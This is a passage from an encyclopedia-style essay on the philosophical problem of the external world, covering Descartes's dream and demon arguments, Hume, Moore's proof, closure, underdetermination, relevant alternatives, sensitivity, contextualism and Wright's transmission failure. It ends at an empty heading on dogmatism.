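# The problem of the external world: can a reasoner justify trusting its perceptions?

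## What is the problem of the external world?

The problem of the external world, a central topic in epistemology, is how anyone can know, or even reasonably believe, anything about what lies outside their own mind. The external world is whatever exists independently of a reasoner's own experiences and thoughts. It includes tables, planets, other people and the reasoner's own body. People learn about these things through their senses. But in a dream, a person can have an experience of a puppy when there is no puppy, and it is not obvious what entitles anyone to trust the experiences they have when they take themselves to be awake.

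Scepticism about the external world is the view that nobody knows anything about it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers today mostly treat this view as the absurd conclusion of an argument whose premises all look plausible, and they try to find the premise that is false. But the philosopher Barry Stroud wrote in *The Problem of the External World* (1984) that he believed the problem has no solution, or only the sceptic's.

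The problem took its modern form in the seventeenth century, when René Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), looked for beliefs he could not doubt, supposing first that he might be dreaming and then that a powerful demon might be deceiving him. David Hume, in the chapter *Of scepticism with regard to the senses* in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), held that no argument establishes the existence of physical things, that nature makes people believe in them regardless, and that "'tis in vain to ask, Whether there be body or not". Immanuel Kant, in *Refutation of Idealism*, which he added to the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787, argued that a person's awareness of their own existence in time proves that there are objects in space outside them. G. E. Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, offered a shorter proof by holding up his two hands. Ludwig Wittgenstein,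 in notes from 1949 to 1951 that his editors later published as *On Certainty*, replied that certainties like Moore's do not rest on reasons but are "hinges" that have to stay put if anyone is to give reasons for anything.

### One cup, four cases

Suppose someone sits at a kitchen table and sees a cup of coffee. Ordinarily, there is a cup on the table, light travels from it to the person's eyes, and the person sees it. But they could have the same experience of a white rim, some brown liquid and a little steam in three other cases. They might be asleep in bed, dreaming of the cup. They might be awake at an empty table and hallucinating. Or they might be only a brain in a tank of nutrients, to which a computer sends the same signals that the optic nerves would have carried from the kitchen. Philosophers call this last case the *brain in a vat*. Massey, in *Skepticism*, credits it to Gilbert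 Harman, who described it in 1973, and to Hilary Putnam, who popularised it in 1981; the film *The Matrix* (1999) adapted it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out the usual terms for these cases. In a *veridical* experience, a person perceives an object as it is. In an *illusion*, the person perceives an object, but it looks different from how it is, as when a white cup looks yellow under a yellow lamp. In a *hallucination*, the experience seems to the person just like seeing a cup, but there is no such cup for them to see. Hallucinations caused by drugs or mental illness may be patchy or easy to recognise, but philosophers define this kind as one that the person cannot tell from real perception by introspection. Most philosophers grant that such an experience could happen, though a few, including J. L. Austin, have disputed it.

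For an experience to be veridical, the cup itself must also cause it in the normal way. Stroud repeats a story of Moore's about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was giving a speech in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was giving one there. His dream matched the facts only by coincidence, and while dreaming he did not know that he was standing in the chamber. Similarly, a person might hallucinate a cup exactly where a real one happens to stand behind a screen.

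The problem of the external world concerns hallucination in the perceptual sense, which differs from the sense in which people now say that chatbots hallucinate. A chatbot hallucinates when it confidently asserts something false that it has made up, such as the title of a book that nobody wrote or a ruling that no court gave. A perceptual hallucination is an experience, and someone can have one without asserting or believing anything false. To borrow an example from Stroud, a person who knows that they have taken a hallucinogenic drug may see their bed heaped with leaves without believing that the leaves are there. The chatbot's error also does not require misleading input, since it may receive exactly the question that the user typed and still invent the answer.

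The dreamed cup and the vat's cup are examples of a *sceptical hypothesis*, a scenario in which everything would seem just as it does now but ordinary beliefs would be false, or at least not knowledge. A belief can be true in such a scenario without being knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* gives the example of a demon who makes a disembodied mind experience having hands in front of it while dangling real, unattached hands there. The victim correctly believes that there are hands in front of it but does not know that there are.

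A sceptical hypothesis is designed so that every test would come out the same whether or not it is true. The possibility that a cup is a hologram doesn't qualify, because a hand would pass through a hologram. Massey considers someone who reasons that their life cannot be a dream, since they have felt pain and pain wakes sleepers. But they learned from experience that pain wakes sleepers, and if their whole life has been a dream, they dreamt that experience too.

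### What the sceptic denies

Sceptics can challenge either knowledge or justification. *Justification* is whatever makes it reasonable to hold a belief, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who looks at a flawless hologram of a cup, with no hint of a trick, is justified in believing that a cup is there, although the belief is false. *Knowledge* also requires that the belief be true, and that its truth not be a matter of luck. Someone who just feels sure that the Milky Way has an even number of stars has about a one in two chance of being right, but if they are right, it is by luck, so they do not know it.

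Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this is not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* retells one version of his case. Smith sees his colleague Jones drive a Ford to work every day, hears him talk about how much he enjoys owning it, and concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. Jones is pretending and doesn't own a Ford, but another colleague, Brown, does. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet hardly anyone would call it knowledge.

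A sceptic who says that nobody *knows* there is a cup on the table may still allow that it is sensible to believe in the cup and drink from it. A sceptic about justification holds that the only reasonable attitude is to suspend judgment about the cup, as most people do about the number of stars in the Milky Way. Scepticism about justification is the more serious threat, because people who lose justification normally lose knowledge too, but they can lose knowledge without losing justification.

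Scepticism gets some of its appeal from the thought that knowledge has to be certain. *Fallibilism* is the view that a belief can be justified, or be knowledge, without being certain. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term in the nineteenth century. Someone who has read the timetable and sees the train at the platform may know that it will leave at noon, even though engines sometimes fail. A minority of philosophers think that fallibilism leads directly to scepticism. But most epistemologists are fallibilists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005) notes, and they tend not to be sceptics. Even at the height of his doubts, Descartes called his old opinions "highly probable" and more reasonable to believe than to deny. He set them aside because he wanted certainty.

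Fallibilism therefore answers the argument that a person who could be wrong about the cup does not know it is there, but not the worry that the experience is no better evidence for the cup than for the vat. Lowering the standard from certainty to probability does not resolve that worry, which is about whether the experience gives any support at all.

### Three questions

Discussions of the problem often run together three questions that a person at the table might ask:

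1. Is there any world beyond my experience?
2. Are my perceptions mostly accurate?
3. Is this particular perception accurate?

Whether there is an external world, whether a person's perceptions are mostly accurate, and whether a particular perception is accurate are questions that can have different answers. A brain in a vat lives in a world beyond its experience, one that contains at least a vat and a computer, yet on the usual reading of the story its perceptions are nearly all wrong. Someone with excellent eyesight who is fooled by a hologram has mostly accurate perceptions but an inaccurate one at that moment. A person who is nearly always deceived may still occasionally see what is there. Only a "no" to the first question would settle the other two, because an experience of a cup on a table cannot be accurate if there is no external world.

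A case against perception as a whole, if there is one, has to rest on something other than a list of its mistakes. Descartes remarked that it is prudent not to place complete confidence in what has deceived us even once, but he saw that errors about very small or distant things give us no reason to doubt the paper in our hand. Stroud compares this to a car that starts promptly every morning for two years at sea level and then fails one freezing morning on top of a mountain. Nobody would conclude from that one failure that they should never trust the car again.

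The opposite inference, from successful checks in particular cases to general confidence in perception, has a similar flaw. Suppose the person does wonder about the cup, because the light is poor and a friend is fond of practical jokes. They switch on the lamp, lean in, pick the cup up, and ask somebody else whether they see it too. These are good checks, and they normally settle the matter. Hume discussed the same sort of correction in *Of the academical or sceptical philosophy* (1748), using the examples of an oar that looks crooked in water and the double image that comes from pressing one eye. He thought such cases show only that we must correct the senses by reasoning about the medium, the distance and the condition of the eye.

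But each of these checks is another perception. The person sees the cup in better light, feels its weight, and hears the friend's answer. The checks tell them about the cup only if those senses are working properly, so they cannot also show that the senses mostly work properly. It is like testing a doubtful banknote against the others in the same wallet. This works if most of the notes are genuine, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether a forger filled the wallet.

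According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005), it seems that nobody can argue for the reliability of their own perception without going in a circle. The person might appeal to their record, since thousands of times a cup has seemed to be there and has turned out to be there. But to use that record, they have to trust their memory of those occasions and the perceptions that confirmed the cup was there, when they reached for it and drank. The record consists of successes only if those perceptions were accurate.

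The agreement of sight, touch and a friend's word counts against the idea that each is wrong separately, because separate errors would be unlikely to match. It counts for much less against a single cause, such as the vat's computer, that produces all three and keeps them consistent. Hume wrote that whether external objects produce our perceptions is a question of fact, and that we settle such questions by experience, but here experience "is, and must be entirely silent". This is because the mind has only its perceptions and can never observe one alongside the object that supposedly caused it.

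Stroud thinks the problem is special because it asks about all of our sensory knowledge at once. People often review particular things they take themselves to know. A juror who has assumed that a suspect was in Cleveland on the night of the crime may ask whether they really know this, and recheck the alibi and the witnesses' credentials. The juror can do so because they are not doubting everything else at the same time. Someone who questions all of their sensory knowledge has nothing of that kind left to consult. Several replies to scepticism begin from the suspicion that this makes the question confused, though it does at least look like the juror's question asked about more things.

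### Must the justification be available to the reasoner?

Whether the failure of the checks matters depends partly on what justification is. Can someone be justified in relying on their perception if they can never show that it is reliable?

*Internalism* is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the person who holds it. Feldman and Conee's *Internalism Defended* collects several definitions of this kind, most of which require the person to have some special access to the justifying factors, for instance by reflecting on their own mind. Feldman and Conee prefer a version that requires only that the factors be part of the person's mental life. *Externalism* rejects internalism and allows justification to depend, at least partly, on facts the person may be unaware of. The most common candidate is reliability, meaning that the process that produced the belief yields mostly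 true beliefs.

If the person at the kitchen table and the brain in the vat have exactly the same experiences, memories and trains of thought, an internalist has to say that they are equally justified in believing that there is a cup of coffee in front of them, although the brain is mistaken. An externalist who judges justification by reliability will say that the person is justified, because eyesight in a kitchen mostly produces true beliefs, and that the brain is not.

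Many people find the verdict on the brain hard to accept, because the brain has reasoned as carefully as its counterpart from the same experiences, and it is difficult to see what it should have done differently. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, reports that externalists have had trouble explaining this intuition away. A second objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his own possession of it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that Norman is not justified, despite his reliability. Some externalists answer that he is. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains, reply that reliability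 is necessary for justification but not sufficient, and that Norman lacks something else.

Externalism is attractive here because it implies that, if perception is reliable, the person at the table is justified in believing in the cup without first proving that they are not in a vat. Critics object that the person cannot tell whether their perception is reliable. Externalists can reply, following David Armstrong, that a correct definition of an albino may be useless for identifying albinos, and that an account of what justification is need not help anyone find out who has it. That seems right, but it does not help someone who wants to find out whether they are justified. Internalists must either identify something within the person's own perspective that favours the kitchen over the vat or explain how a person can be justified without it.

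## How do the sceptical arguments work, and where can they be resisted?

The most famous arguments for scepticism about the external world come from Descartes, who hoped to overcome his doubts. He began with a case where the senses seem to work as well as they ever do.

### Dreams and the demon

In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* Descartes sits by a fire in his dressing gown with a piece of paper in his hand. He has often dreamt of just such a scene while lying undressed in bed. His present experience seems more distinct than a dream, but he remembers that similar illusions have fooled him in his sleep, and he can find no sure mark that separates waking from dreaming. One way to set out his reasoning is this:

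1. If I know through my senses that I am sitting by the fire, then I can tell that I am not dreaming.
2. I cannot tell that I am not dreaming, because no sure mark separates waking experience from a dream.
3. So I do not know through my senses that I am sitting by the fire.
4. If I do not know even this through my senses, I know nothing about the world around me through them.
5. So I know nothing about the world around me through my senses.

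Stroud defends Descartes's move from doubt about one fire to doubt about everything we perceive, though it looks hasty. Descartes reasons like a geometer who proves something about one isosceles triangle using only features that every isosceles triangle has, rather than like someone who meets two red-haired men and draws a conclusion about all of them. The fire is close, large and in plain view, and it is hard to see how anyone could be better placed to learn something by looking. If Descartes does not know that there is a fire, someone squinting at a distant tower does not know that there is a tower.

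A better place to resist is the claim that a waking person cannot tell that he is awake. This does not follow from the fact that a dreamer cannot tell that he is dreaming. A sober man can tell that he is sober, even though a drunk man may be unable to tell that he is drunk. The sceptic will ask how the waking person can tell, and any answer has to name something that a dream could not also contain.

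Descartes thought that many beliefs survive the dream argument. Painters who invent sirens and satyrs combine parts of real animals, and even a wholly new creature would need real colours. By analogy, his hands and the fire might be imaginary without shape, size and number being imaginary too. Arithmetic also survives, since two and three make five whether he is asleep or awake.

Descartes therefore turned to a stronger supposition, that an all-powerful God could have made it seem to him that there is an earth and a sky when there is neither, and could make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. He answers the objection that a good God would not do this by saying that goodness would seem to rule out occasional deception as well, and he is certainly deceived occasionally. Denying that God exists does not help, because if fate or chance produced him, his maker was less powerful, and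 he thinks this makes it more probable that he is so imperfect as to go wrong all the time. He introduces the malignant demon only after these arguments, to keep the doubt in mind when habit draws him back to his old beliefs.

1. A sufficiently powerful deceiver could give me all my present experiences even if there were no earth, no sky and no bodies.
2. Nothing I know of rules out such a deceiver.
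3. So there is some ground for doubting everything I believe about the external world.
4. I should withhold assent from anything I have some ground to doubt, just as I would if it were plainly false.
5. So I should withhold assent from everything I believe about the external world.

Fallibilists reject the rule about withholding assent, and Descartes adopted it only for an inquiry whose aim, as he put it, was "not action but knowledge". If the demon argument is meant to show that our beliefs about the world are unreasonable, it fails at this point.

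Descartes tried to answer his doubt by proving that God exists and is not a deceiver. Hume objected that if God's truthfulness guaranteed the senses, they would never err, and that someone who doubts the whole external world will struggle to find any argument for God's existence. He also thought that a doubt as general as Descartes's would be incurable if anyone really had it, because they could reason against it only with the faculties they doubted.

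### Hume's argument about the senses

A sceptic who doesn't demand certainty can still argue, as Hume did, that experience gives no support to beliefs about external things. Hume held that people infer one matter of fact from another only by cause and effect, and that they learn what causes what by repeatedly observing two kinds of thing together. Someone who has often found fire where there was smoke may infer a fire from smoke alone.

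In the *Treatise*, Hume applies this account to perception. To infer a cup from the experience of a cup in the same way, a person would need to have observed cups together with experiences of cups. Nobody can do this if, as Hume held, only perceptions are ever present to the mind. A person can therefore learn from past experience that one perception tends to follow another, such as the feeling of warmth after the sight of a steaming cup, but not that either perception comes from a cup. Hume adds that even if we could infer that our perceptions have external causes, we would have no reason to think that the causes resemble them.

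Hume concludes that experience has no bearing on whether our cup-experiences are caused by cups, by the mind itself or by some unknown spirit. He is not merely saying that cups are unlikely, so even a fallibilist, who accepts that beliefs can be justified without being certain, still has to answer him.

Two of Hume's assumptions can be challenged. The first is that only perceptions are present to the mind. Hume argues that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, although the real table does not change, so what we had before us must have been an image. But a table that keeps its size should look smaller from further away, so this is just what we would expect if we were seeing the table itself. The second assumption is that we can infer unobserved things only by extending regularities we have observed. Hume describes sitting in his room, hearing a door behind him and seeing a porter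 arrive with a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away. He makes sense of this by supposing that the door, the stairs and the sea between him and his friend went on existing while he did not perceive them. He denies that this is ordinary causal reasoning, because it credits objects with more regularity than his perceptions ever had. Many philosophers would reply that it is a good inference of another kind, an inference to the best explanation, though whether that reply works is a large question in itself.

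Ludwig's *Skepticism, Logical Independence, and Epistemic Priority* gives a modern version of the argument that does without Hume's theory of causal reasoning. It derives scepticism from two assumptions. The first is that facts about our minds and facts about the external world are logically independent, so that neither entails the other or makes it more or less probable. The second is that all our evidence about the external world consists of facts about our own minds. If both are true, we cannot infer facts about the world from facts about our minds by reasoning alone. We cannot establish a correlation between them by observation either, because that would require access to the world that did not go through facts about our minds. Ludwig concludes that we could not show even that our beliefs about the world are minimally justified.

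Externalists can accept this and still hold that the beliefs are justified. Ludwig replies that externalism does not solve the original problem, which was to show that they are justified. On his view, the only way to escape scepticism is to deny that mind and world are logically independent.

### The closure argument

Most recent discussion concerns an argument that relies on *closure*, the principle that if you are justified in believing something, you are justified in believing what you can see follows from it. If a juror is justified in believing that the suspect spent the whole night in Cleveland, the juror is justified in believing that he did not spend part of it in Boston. Applied to sceptical hypotheses, the principle yields this argument:

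1. If I am justified in believing that I have hands, then I am justified in believing that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
2. I am not justified in believing that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I am not justified in believing that I have hands.

The restriction to what you can see follows is needed because a person may be justified in believing some axioms without being justified in believing a theorem that takes three hundred pages to derive from them. The restriction does not weaken the sceptic's argument, since it is easy to see that someone with hands is not a handless brain.

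The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that closure does not depend on a strict notion of justification. Suppose justification comes in degrees and my evidence makes it 70 per cent probable that I have hands. If I have hands, I am not a handless brain in a vat, so it must be at least 70 per cent probable that I am not one. Wherever we set the standard for justified belief, if "I have hands" meets it, so does "I am not a handless brain in a vat". A sceptic can accept any standard, however low, and argue that our belief that we are not in a vat fails to meet it.

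Philosophy Talk's *Two Skeptical Arguments* describes a sceptical argument with a stronger premise, that evidence gives a person knowledge only if it rules out every alternative. A fallibilist can reject that premise, but rejecting closure is much harder. If we accept closure, the argument that relies on it seems to depend entirely on the claim that I am not justified in believing that I am not in a vat. The usual support for that claim is that my experience would be the same either way.

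### The underdetermination argument

That thought also gives the sceptic an argument that does not mention closure. Suppose that somebody at a zoo believes that the animal in front of them is a zebra, but has no idea that zebras look different from crocodiles. What they see gives them no more reason to think it a zebra than a crocodile, so it gives them no good reason to think it a zebra. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science generalises this into the *underdetermination principle*: if two claims obviously cannot both be true, and your reasons do not on balance favour one over the other, then you lack reasons to believe either. Applied to the cup, it gives the following argument:

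1. "There is a cup in front of me" and "I am a brain in a vat, hallucinating a cup that is not there" obviously cannot both be true.
2. If two claims obviously cannot both be true, and my reasons do not on balance favour the first over the second, then I lack reasons to believe the first.
3. My reasons do not on balance favour the cup over the vat, since everything would seem the same to me in either case.
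4. So I lack reasons to believe that there is a cup in front of me.

This argument does not depend on demanding certainty, since it would fail if my reasons favoured the cup even slightly.

In terms of probability, evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it is more likely if the first is true than if the second is. The vat hypothesis predicts exactly the experiences I am having, so they cannot count against it. If the kitchen hypothesis is still more probable, it must have a higher *prior probability*, the probability a hypothesis has before we take the evidence into account. Reasons for giving it a higher prior would have to come from something other than how things look, such as the simplicity of the kitchen hypothesis or the strangeness of the vat hypothesis.

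Timothy Williamson, by contrast, denies that the evidence is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person's evidence consists of what they know, not of their experiences. The person in the kitchen knows that there is a cup, so the cup is part of their evidence. The brain in the vat does not know this, so it has less evidence, although it cannot tell that it has less. The two cases are therefore asymmetrical in the same way as those of the drunk man and the sober one. The position is coherent, but it assumes that the person in the kitchen knows that there is a cup, which a sceptic will not grant. It still shows that someone who does have such knowledge need not give it up merely because a brain in a vat would feel equally confident.

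### Why an answer to one argument may not answer the other

The closure and underdetermination arguments share their examples, and people often treat them as one. Duncan Pritchard argues in *Epistemic Angst* that they are logically distinct problems and that a solution to scepticism needs two parts.

The closure argument requires me to be justified in believing that I am not in a vat, whereas the underdetermination argument requires only that my reasons favour the kitchen over the vat. If I somehow establish that there is a 60 per cent chance that I am in a kitchen and a 40 per cent chance that I am in a vat, my reasons favour the kitchen and the underdetermination argument fails. But with a 40 per cent chance that I am in a vat, I am hardly justified in believing that I am not, so the closure argument is as strong as before.

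Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, think that nobody needs evidence that they are not a brain in a vat, because our certainty that we are not radically deceived is part of what makes giving reasons possible. If that is right, my lack of such evidence no longer undermines my other beliefs, but my experience is still no better evidence that the cup is there. Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, concludes that a Wittgensteinian reply of this kind can deal with the closure argument but does not help against the other argument.

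The underdetermination argument may be the more basic of the two, as Adam Leite argues in *Skepticism, Sensitivity, and Closure* (2004). A dream can match the facts, as the Duke of Devonshire's did, so the truth of "there is a table here" does not imply that I am not dreaming. The sceptic therefore cannot use closure unless the hypothesis also includes the claim that the belief is false, as in "I am dreaming that there is a table here, and there is no table". But then only the second half conflicts with my belief, and I could know that the combined hypothesis is false just by knowing that there is a table. To show that I do not know there is a table, the sceptic needs a further argument, and the obvious one is that my evidence for the table is inadequate.

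The hypothesis that I am a handless brain in a vat has the same structure, since my belief that I have hands conflicts only with the handless part. A sceptic can reply that it would be absurd to rule out the vat by pointing to one's hands. Moore did something very similar, and whether he was entitled to depends on what experience can justify.

### Denying closure

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism* treats scepticism as a paradox made of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The claims are that I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat, that if I do not know this then I do not know very much, and that I do know a great deal. Moore and the sceptic both accept the second claim. Fred Dretske rejected it in *Epistemic Operators* (1970).

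Dretske pointed out that many things we say about a fact do not carry over to its consequences. It is strange to find tomatoes growing in an apple tree, and tomatoes are physical objects, but it is not strange to find physical objects growing in an apple tree. He thought that knowledge and reasons for belief carry over to some consequences (anyone who knows that it is cold and wet knows that it is wet) but not to all.

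Dretske's best-known example is a father who takes his son to the zoo and tells him that the animals in a pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. Most people would say that the father knows this. If the animals are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised. Yet Dretske thinks the father doesn't know that they are not disguised mules, because he hasn't examined them closely or asked the staff, and the stripes and the sign would be there in either case. "In this I agree with the skeptic," Dretske writes, but he doesn't conclude that the father fails to know that they are zebras.

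To explain how this could be, Dretske compares knowing with explaining. If Brenda turned down dessert because she was full, that explains why she did not order some and eat it. It does not explain why she did not order some and throw it at the waiter, although her not ordering any implies that she didn't do that either. An explanation works within a range of *relevant alternatives*, which are roughly the things that might have happened instead. Similarly, knowing that the animals are zebras means knowing that they are zebras rather than lions or giraffes. Disguised mules are not normally in the range, and the vat never is. Dretske admitted that arguments from analogy are weak.

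The zebra case may not be a counterexample to closure, because closure does not require the father to have the *same* evidence for both beliefs. The stripes do not help him rule out a disguised mule, but from years of experience with people and zoos he may know that zoos do not go to such trouble for no reason. Dretske replied that this experience makes the disguise implausible without giving the father knowledge that there is none, though a fallibilist may well disagree. This defence of closure does not extend to the vat case, because the father learned about zoos through his senses, and we have no comparable background knowledge about how often brains are in vats.

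Robert Nozick reached the same position in 1981 through a general theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, I know something when it is true, I believe it, I would believe it if it were true, and I would not believe it if it were false. The last condition is called *sensitivity*. To test whether a belief is sensitive, we take the situations in which it is false, consider the one most like the actual situation, and ask whether I would still hold the belief by the same method. If I had no hands, I would probably have lost them in an accident, and I would have noticed. So my belief that I have hands is sensitive. But if I were a brain in a vat, I would still believe that I was not one, so that belief is not sensitive. I can therefore know that I have hands without knowing that I am not a brain in a vat.

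Dretske's view allows a person to say, "I know that I have hands, and I know that anyone with hands is not a handless brain in a vat, but I don't know that I am not a handless brain in a vat." Similarly, if the father in Dretske's zoo example were asked by his son whether the animals might be disguised mules, he would have to answer that for all he knows they are, and then insist that he knows they are zebras. Each half of these statements may sound acceptable alone, but the second seems to take back the first. This does not refute the view, since people can get used to a surprising theory, but most philosophers would want a strong independent reason before accepting it.

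Sensitivity does not provide one, because it seems to exclude things we plainly know. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, you leave a glass of ice-cold lemonade in the hot sun and, half an hour later, conclude indoors that it is no longer cold. Surely you know this, although you would have believed it even if the lemonade had somehow stayed cold. Leite doubts that this example works, because if the lemonade were still cold, that might be because you had taken it inside with you, and then you would not have believed that it had warmed up. He prefers another example. Writing in 2004, he knew that George W. Bush was President. If Bush had ceased to be President that minute, the cause would have been something like a sudden heart attack, and Leite would have gone on believing that Bush was President until he heard the news.

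If sensitivity is not required for knowledge, the sceptic cannot argue that I do not know I am outside the vat merely because I would believe this even if I were in it. Nozick thought the sceptic also contradicted himself by relying on both sensitivity and closure. Leite shows that the sceptic can consistently accept both, by holding that sensitivity is one of several requirements for knowledge that together are so strict that nobody knows anything. There would then be no counterexamples to closure.

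Ernest Sosa keeps closure and denies the sceptic's other premise by using a different condition, safety. A belief is *safe* if the person would not easily have held it, on the same basis, without its being true. Sosa thinks that people confuse safety with sensitivity, and so suppose that they do not know that they are not in a vat. If the world is roughly as we take it to be, the vat is a remote possibility, and my belief that I am not in one could not easily have been false. But safety has counterexamples of its own, and it assures me only that my belief is safe if I am in fact in a normal world. I cannot learn from the theory whether I am in one.

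Dretske and Nozick concede a lot to the sceptic by accepting that nobody knows that they are not a brain in a vat. They preserve our knowledge of cups and zebras by denying that it requires knowing this. But the underdetermination argument does not rely on that requirement. It requires the father's evidence to favour zebras over disguised mules, and Dretske himself says that this evidence has been "effectively neutralized" on that point. To resist the argument, he would have to say that evidence needs to favour a belief only over the relevant alternatives, and the sceptic will ask why the vat is not one of them.

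### Contextualism

*Contextualists*, among them Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose, keep closure and avoid the odd conjunctions by arguing that the standards for words like "know" and "justified" vary with the conversation, as they do for "tall". A ten-year-old may count as tall in a classroom but not in a discussion of professional basketball, so a person who calls him tall in the first setting and one who denies it in the second may both be right. Similarly, a person counts as "justified" in believing something when their degree of justification exceeds a threshold set by the conversation.

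At breakfast, the threshold for truly saying "I know" is low. A person can truly say "I know that there is a cup here" and, if the question came up without raising the standard, "I know that I am not in a vat". In a philosophy seminar, the threshold is so high that both sentences are false. No single standard makes it true to say that one knows about the cup but not about the vat, so closure survives. The sceptical argument seems compelling because it is sound by the seminar's standard, and its conclusion seems absurd because we judge it by the everyday standard.

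DeRose proposed a rule for how the standards for knowledge rise. When someone asserts that a person knows or does not know something, the situations that matter expand to include the nearest ones in which that thing is false, and the person's beliefs have to match the facts in all of them. The nearest situation in which I have no hands is not far away, so talk about hands raises the standard very little. The nearest one in which I am a brain in a vat is much further away, and few ordinary beliefs would match the facts in every situation up to that distance. This explains why mentioning the vat seems to destroy knowledge. Leite objects that the rule sometimes sets the standard too high. If he had said in 2004 that he knew Bush was President, the rule would have required his belief to be sensitive, meaning that he would not have held it if it were false. His belief was not sensitive, but nobody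 would have disputed his claim.

Contextualists concede that the sceptic's claim "you do not know that you have hands" is true when made in a seminar. They can add that it does not contradict our everyday claims to know such things, because the seminar applies a stricter standard for "know". Similarly, a basketball scout who says a student is not tall does not contradict a schoolteacher who says the student is tall. A sceptic may answer that the question was always about the strict standard, so it does not help that people also use "know" more loosely.

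The more serious problem for contextualism is that the sceptic need not rely on a strict standard. The sceptic claims that we have *no* justification for believing that we are not in a vat. Lowering the pass mark of an exam from 70 to 40 helps a student who scored 50, but not one who scored zero. Contextualists say that we have enough justification for ordinary purposes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing in contextualism itself shows that we have any. They need a separate argument for that.

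The same gap affects a related view, on which the standard depends on what is at stake for the person who holds the belief. A faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may be enough for someone who is thirsty but not for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. This seems right about orange juice, but in both cases the memory must already provide some evidence.

Pritchard, in *Contextualism and radical scepticism*, therefore finds that standard contextualism makes some headway against the closure argument but fails against underdetermination. He also considers a revised version on which both the threshold and the reasons we can truly ascribe to people vary with the conversation. In everyday conversation, a person's reason for believing in the cup could be that they *see* it. Since nobody sees a cup that is not there, this reason favours the cup over the vat as strongly as any reason could. But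 the reply then depends mainly on whether seeing a cup gives a person a better reason than merely seeming to see one, rather than on shifting standards.

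## Does having an experience justify believing what it shows?

In a 1939 lecture at the British Academy, Moore tried to prove that external things exist by showing the audience his hands. He gestured with his right hand and said "Here is one hand", then gestured with his left and added "and here is another". He concluded that two human hands existed at that moment, and therefore that external things existed. He called the proof perfectly rigorous and said he could give many others like it.

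Moore held that in a proof the premise must differ from the conclusion, the person giving the proof must know the premise, and the conclusion must follow from it. He thought his own proof met these conditions. Its premise was more specific than its conclusion, since two hands might have existed somewhere even if none had been where he pointed. The conclusion plainly followed, and he found it absurd to suggest that he merely believed the premise without knowing it. He added that we accept proofs of this sort all the time. If someone doubts that a page contains three misprints, we can settle the matter by pointing to them.

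Moore expected many in his audience to be dissatisfied and to want a proof of the premise as well. He did not believe he could give one, because he would have to prove that he was not dreaming. He claimed to have conclusive evidence that he was awake, but he could not say what all of it was. He denied that this spoiled his proof, since people can know things they cannot prove.

Moore also replied to Bertrand Russell, whose case for doubt rested on four assumptions, one of which was that a belief based on induction or analogy is never certain knowledge. Moore found it more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than that any one of the four was true. That is a reason to suspect that the sceptic has made a mistake, but it does not show where.

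In *Moore's Fourth Condition* (2026), Doulas argues from new archival evidence that Moore meant his proof to refute a kind of idealism, the family of views on which reality depends on minds, and not radical scepticism. If so, the common complaint that he begged the question against the sceptic misses his purpose. But philosophers have mostly discussed the proof as a reply to scepticism, and it seems to achieve nothing as one.

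### Why a valid proof can fail

Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, explains the failure by distinguishing closure from *transmission*. Closure requires only that someone justified in believing the premise is also justified in believing the conclusion. Justification transmits when the person can gain justification for the conclusion through the premise, perhaps for the first time.

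Evidence for a claim often transmits to what the claim implies. If Jones has just eaten a risotto made with deadly toadstools, that is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose of poison, and so that he will shortly die. But suppose we see Jones put a cross on a ballot paper, infer that he has voted, and infer from this that an election is taking place. In a society that held practice elections as often as real ones, the cross would be no evidence that Jones had voted. We would first need some other reason to think the election was real, and seeing him mark the ballot would then give us no further evidence that it was.

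Wright gives a similar example about football. Near a film studio, a scene in which a ball flies into the net is as likely to be staged as real. If a bystander assures us that the match is real, we can conclude that someone has scored a goal. A goal requires a real match, so closure holds, but our only reason to believe the match is real is still what the bystander told us.

Wright thinks that a sceptic can find the same fault in Moore's proof, once it includes the evidence for the premise:

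1. I am having an experience just like that of seeing my own raised hand.
2. Here is a hand.
3. There is a material world, since any hand is a material object.

The sceptic says that Moore's experience of a hand supports his belief that he has a hand only if he already has reason to think that there is a material world and that experience mostly reveals it. If so, his belief about the hand cannot give him his reason for believing in the material world.

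This alone does not lead to scepticism, any more than the ballot example makes us sceptics about elections. We can find out about elections in other ways. To reach a sceptical conclusion, Wright's sceptic needs some further claims:

1. Only the inconclusive evidence of the senses can justify particular beliefs about the material world.
2. This evidence has force only for someone with independent justification for believing that there is a material world.
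3. So nobody can justify the belief in a material world by accumulating particular perceptions.
4. Nothing else can justify that belief.
5. The belief needs justification, because it could be false.

If this is right, everything we believe about the material world rests on an assumption we have no grounds for and can never justify. Wright notes that the same problem arises for beliefs about other minds and the past. When an injured player screams and clutches a shattered shin, we take it as evidence of pain only because we already accept that other people have minds.

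Wright himself thinks we may be entitled to accept without evidence that there is a material world. Other philosophers argue that we have evidence for it, because a real world best explains our experience. Others reply that the evidence of experience needs no prior support, or that it can be conclusive.

### Dogmatism

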